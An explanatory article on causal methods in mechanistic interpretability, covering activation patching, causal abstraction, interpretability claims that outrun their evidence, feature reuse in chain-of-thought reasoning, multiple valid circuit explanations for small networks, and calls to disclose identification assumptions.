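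Distributed alignment search, which learns whichever direction changes the output most, scored 9.95. But the search can also make a model produce arbitrary outputs unrelated to grammar. After adjustment for this, the search scored 2.48 and the probe scored 3.79. Much of a large patching effect can therefore be due to the search that found the patch.

### Causal abstraction

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction addresses this by testing whether swapping an internal state has the same effect as swapping a variable in a proposed algorithm. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers to get a sum, S, then adds the third, and that a particular neuron holds S.

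On the input (1, 3, 5), the algorithm computes S = 1 + 3 = 4 and outputs 9. On (4, 5, 6), it computes S = 4 + 5 = 9 and outputs 15. Replacing the first S with the second gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researchers then copy the neuron's activation from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 3, 5). An output of 14 supports the hypothesis that the neuron holds S. If it instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. Both algorithms give the same sum for every input, so ordinary tests of the network's outputs cannot show which one it uses.

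Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A model can have perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and still score poorly on swaps. Mediation analysis fits into this framework as the case where the algorithm has three variables: an input, a mediator and an output.

The hard part is deciding which activations to match with which variable. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers search for a map from activations to variables, usually a linear one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map is not restricted in this way. Intuitively, a sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. With such a map, researchers can learn nothing about the network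 from a perfect match unless they also assume something about how networks encode information.

One such assumption is that the map is linear, and it has some support. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, and researchers may have missed some in larger models because they mostly search with linear maps.

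### Claims that go beyond the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals by Pearl's three kinds of question: association, intervention and counterfactual. Its example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests.

A probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, even if that layer doesn't compute the refusal. For example, an earlier layer may have detected violent vocabulary, which affects both the activations and the refusal.

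If a researcher changes the activations at one layer and the refusal rate changes, then intervening at that layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the effect may not extend to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. To answer a counterfactual question, the researcher takes a single prompt on which a jailbreak worked and determines what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer holds for that run, and applying it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

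Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list common cases in which a claim exceeds its evidence. The table gives a selection.

| Evidence | Claim it may seem to support | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a concept | The model computes with the concept | The activations contain information about it |
| A circuit reproduces a behaviour | This is the circuit for the behaviour | It is one such circuit, and there may be others |
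| Patching a component changes the output | The behaviour needs this component | The patch is enough to shift the output |
| Adding a vector makes the model more polite | The model has a politeness variable | The vector is a way to control politeness |
| A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well | Its features are the model's own concepts | They are one sparse description that fits |
| An effect holds on the tested prompts | The mechanism works in general | The effect holds on those prompts |

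In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods justified. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, and the team attributes it to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

A component can be enough to produce a behaviour without being needed for it, because networks can have backups. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the right answer alone. Restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the answer, but disrupting either one in a clean run changes nothing. If both heads are needed, restoring one doesn't recover the answer, but disrupting one breaks the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues therefore endorse both restoring and disrupting components.

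A claim that the model needs a component also has to specify what removing the component means. Researchers can rerun the model on the same prompt with the component's activation set to zero, set to its average, or copied from another text. These methods can give different results, and nothing in the network determines which one to use.

### Two kinds of score for written reasoning

A recent experiment on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, shows how much the results of associations and interventions can differ. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters to answer questions both directly and after writing out their reasoning. They kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed, and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in each run when the model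 gave its answer.

Three scores measured how similar the two lists were. The first is the cosine similarity of the feature strengths. The second, the Jaccard score, is the share of all active features that were active in both runs. The third, recall, measures how strongly the features from the direct run reappeared after reasoning. A fourth score came from an intervention. The researchers removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded the fall in the probability of the answer:

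Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

If similarity were a good guide to what matters, questions with high similarity would also have a high Δp. The table shows the rank correlations between similarity and Δp, averaged over layers, on LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means identical rankings.

| Model | Cosine and Δp | Jaccard and Δp | Recall and Δp | Average Δp |
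|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

Across the four sets of questions, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.22. Questions with above-median cosine similarity had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

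Some of these correlations are low partly because Δp had little room to vary. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the median Δp for both Qwen models was 1.00, the highest possible value. But the correlations were just as low for Llama on LogiQA, where the median was 0.12, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Feature strength may confound this intervention. For Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Easy, removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by 0.82, compared with 0.05 for the same number of randomly chosen features active in only one of the runs. Removing the same number of the most strongly active features, shared or not, also lowered it by 0.82. A strong feature is probably more likely both to appear in both runs and to affect the answer, so the shared features may matter because they are strong. Wang and colleagues also removed unshared features until the total change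 to the activations was about as large as when they removed the shared ones, and the probability fell by only 0.07. This is evidence against the strength explanation but doesn't rule it out, since many weak features can add up to the same total.

Even a high Δp shows only that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after reasoning, not that the written reasoning produced the answer. Removing the shared features from the run with reasoning had similar effects, but this also tests the features rather than the text. Wang and colleagues say that they measure causal feature reuse, and note that there is no established measure of faithful reasoning to check their measure against.

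### Several explanations for one network

When a circuit passes every intervention test, other circuits may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this in many ways, such as checking that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, or checking whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true.

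The researchers first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fit the activations of each circuit's neurons and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Finally, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm.

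These counts depend on how finely one distinguishes explanations. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two conflicting explanations, and they count a circuit with an extra, idle neuron separately. XOR is also a simple test, with only four combinations of inputs. When they trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four.

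When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. None of these networks is a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could be less severe in one, but they argue that anyone who expects this should explain why.

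### Stating the assumptions

If several explanations pass the same test, only an assumption can justify choosing one of them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state such assumptions. For activation patching, they list three:

- The chosen components include every route by which the cause reaches the output.
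- The patch does not open a route that is normally dormant.
- The measured score reflects the behaviour of interest.

In 2023, researchers used patching to identify a GPT-2 circuit that works out who receives something in a sentence. A year later, others showed that patching part of an activation can produce the expected change in behaviour through a direction that the model may not normally rely on. A successful patch can therefore give a misleading picture of what happens in an ordinary run.

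Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers on methods such as patching, probing and sparse autoencoders. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three partly did so. The other two distinguished them, and both were critiques of existing methods. One was Canby and colleagues' work on completeness and selectivity.

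Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. This second result is weak evidence, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract rarely reveals whether the main text has such a section. The two coders also agreed only modestly on how much a paper disclosed (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a test score for an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved.

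The first audit used full texts, but it had a single coder, and Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately. They don't present either audit as an estimate of how common the problem is. Their argument doesn't depend on the counts, since a causal conclusion needs assumptions whether or not anyone writes them down. They ask authors to name those assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

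### Methods that only have to work

Some researchers think this asks for too much. On the pragmatic view, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues attribute to Nanda and others, researchers should choose a measurable task that would advance a larger goal and judge methods by their results on that task. If adding a vector to a model's activations reliably makes the model refuse dangerous requests, it may not matter whether the vector is the model's own representation of refusal. Researchers have used concepts extracted from a chess program to improve grandmasters' play without first having to prove that those were the program's only possible concepts.

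Scientists have often worked without a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. In the dispute over dormant routes, defenders of distributed alignment search replied that their explanations still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good answer if the aim is prediction and control, but not if the aim is to describe what the model does when nobody intervenes.

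Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on one task may not last when conditions change. Edits to a model's stored facts can fail when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors can have the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs. Two explanations that work equally well on the test task may not do so elsewhere, as happened with the lie detectors that had learned to detect something other than falsehood. Success on the task is therefore informative only to the extent that it rules out explanations that would fail in actual use.

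A pragmatist can accept much of this and respond by testing under more varied conditions. Identification theory helps in choosing which conditions to vary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method cannot separate them, however well it reconstructs the activations. This is the same failure of positivity as in the film reviews where Spielberg's name always accompanied praise, and it has the same remedy, which is to add texts in which one changes without the other. A proof of identification, however, holds only if its assumptions are true of the model and the texts in question.

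How precisely one must identify a concept also depends on the purpose. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, a classifier can work with a description that mixes several concepts, as long as a linear boundary still separates the classes. Steering may need only the group of dimensions that related concepts share. Editing a single fact without changing related ones requires isolating it from everything else.
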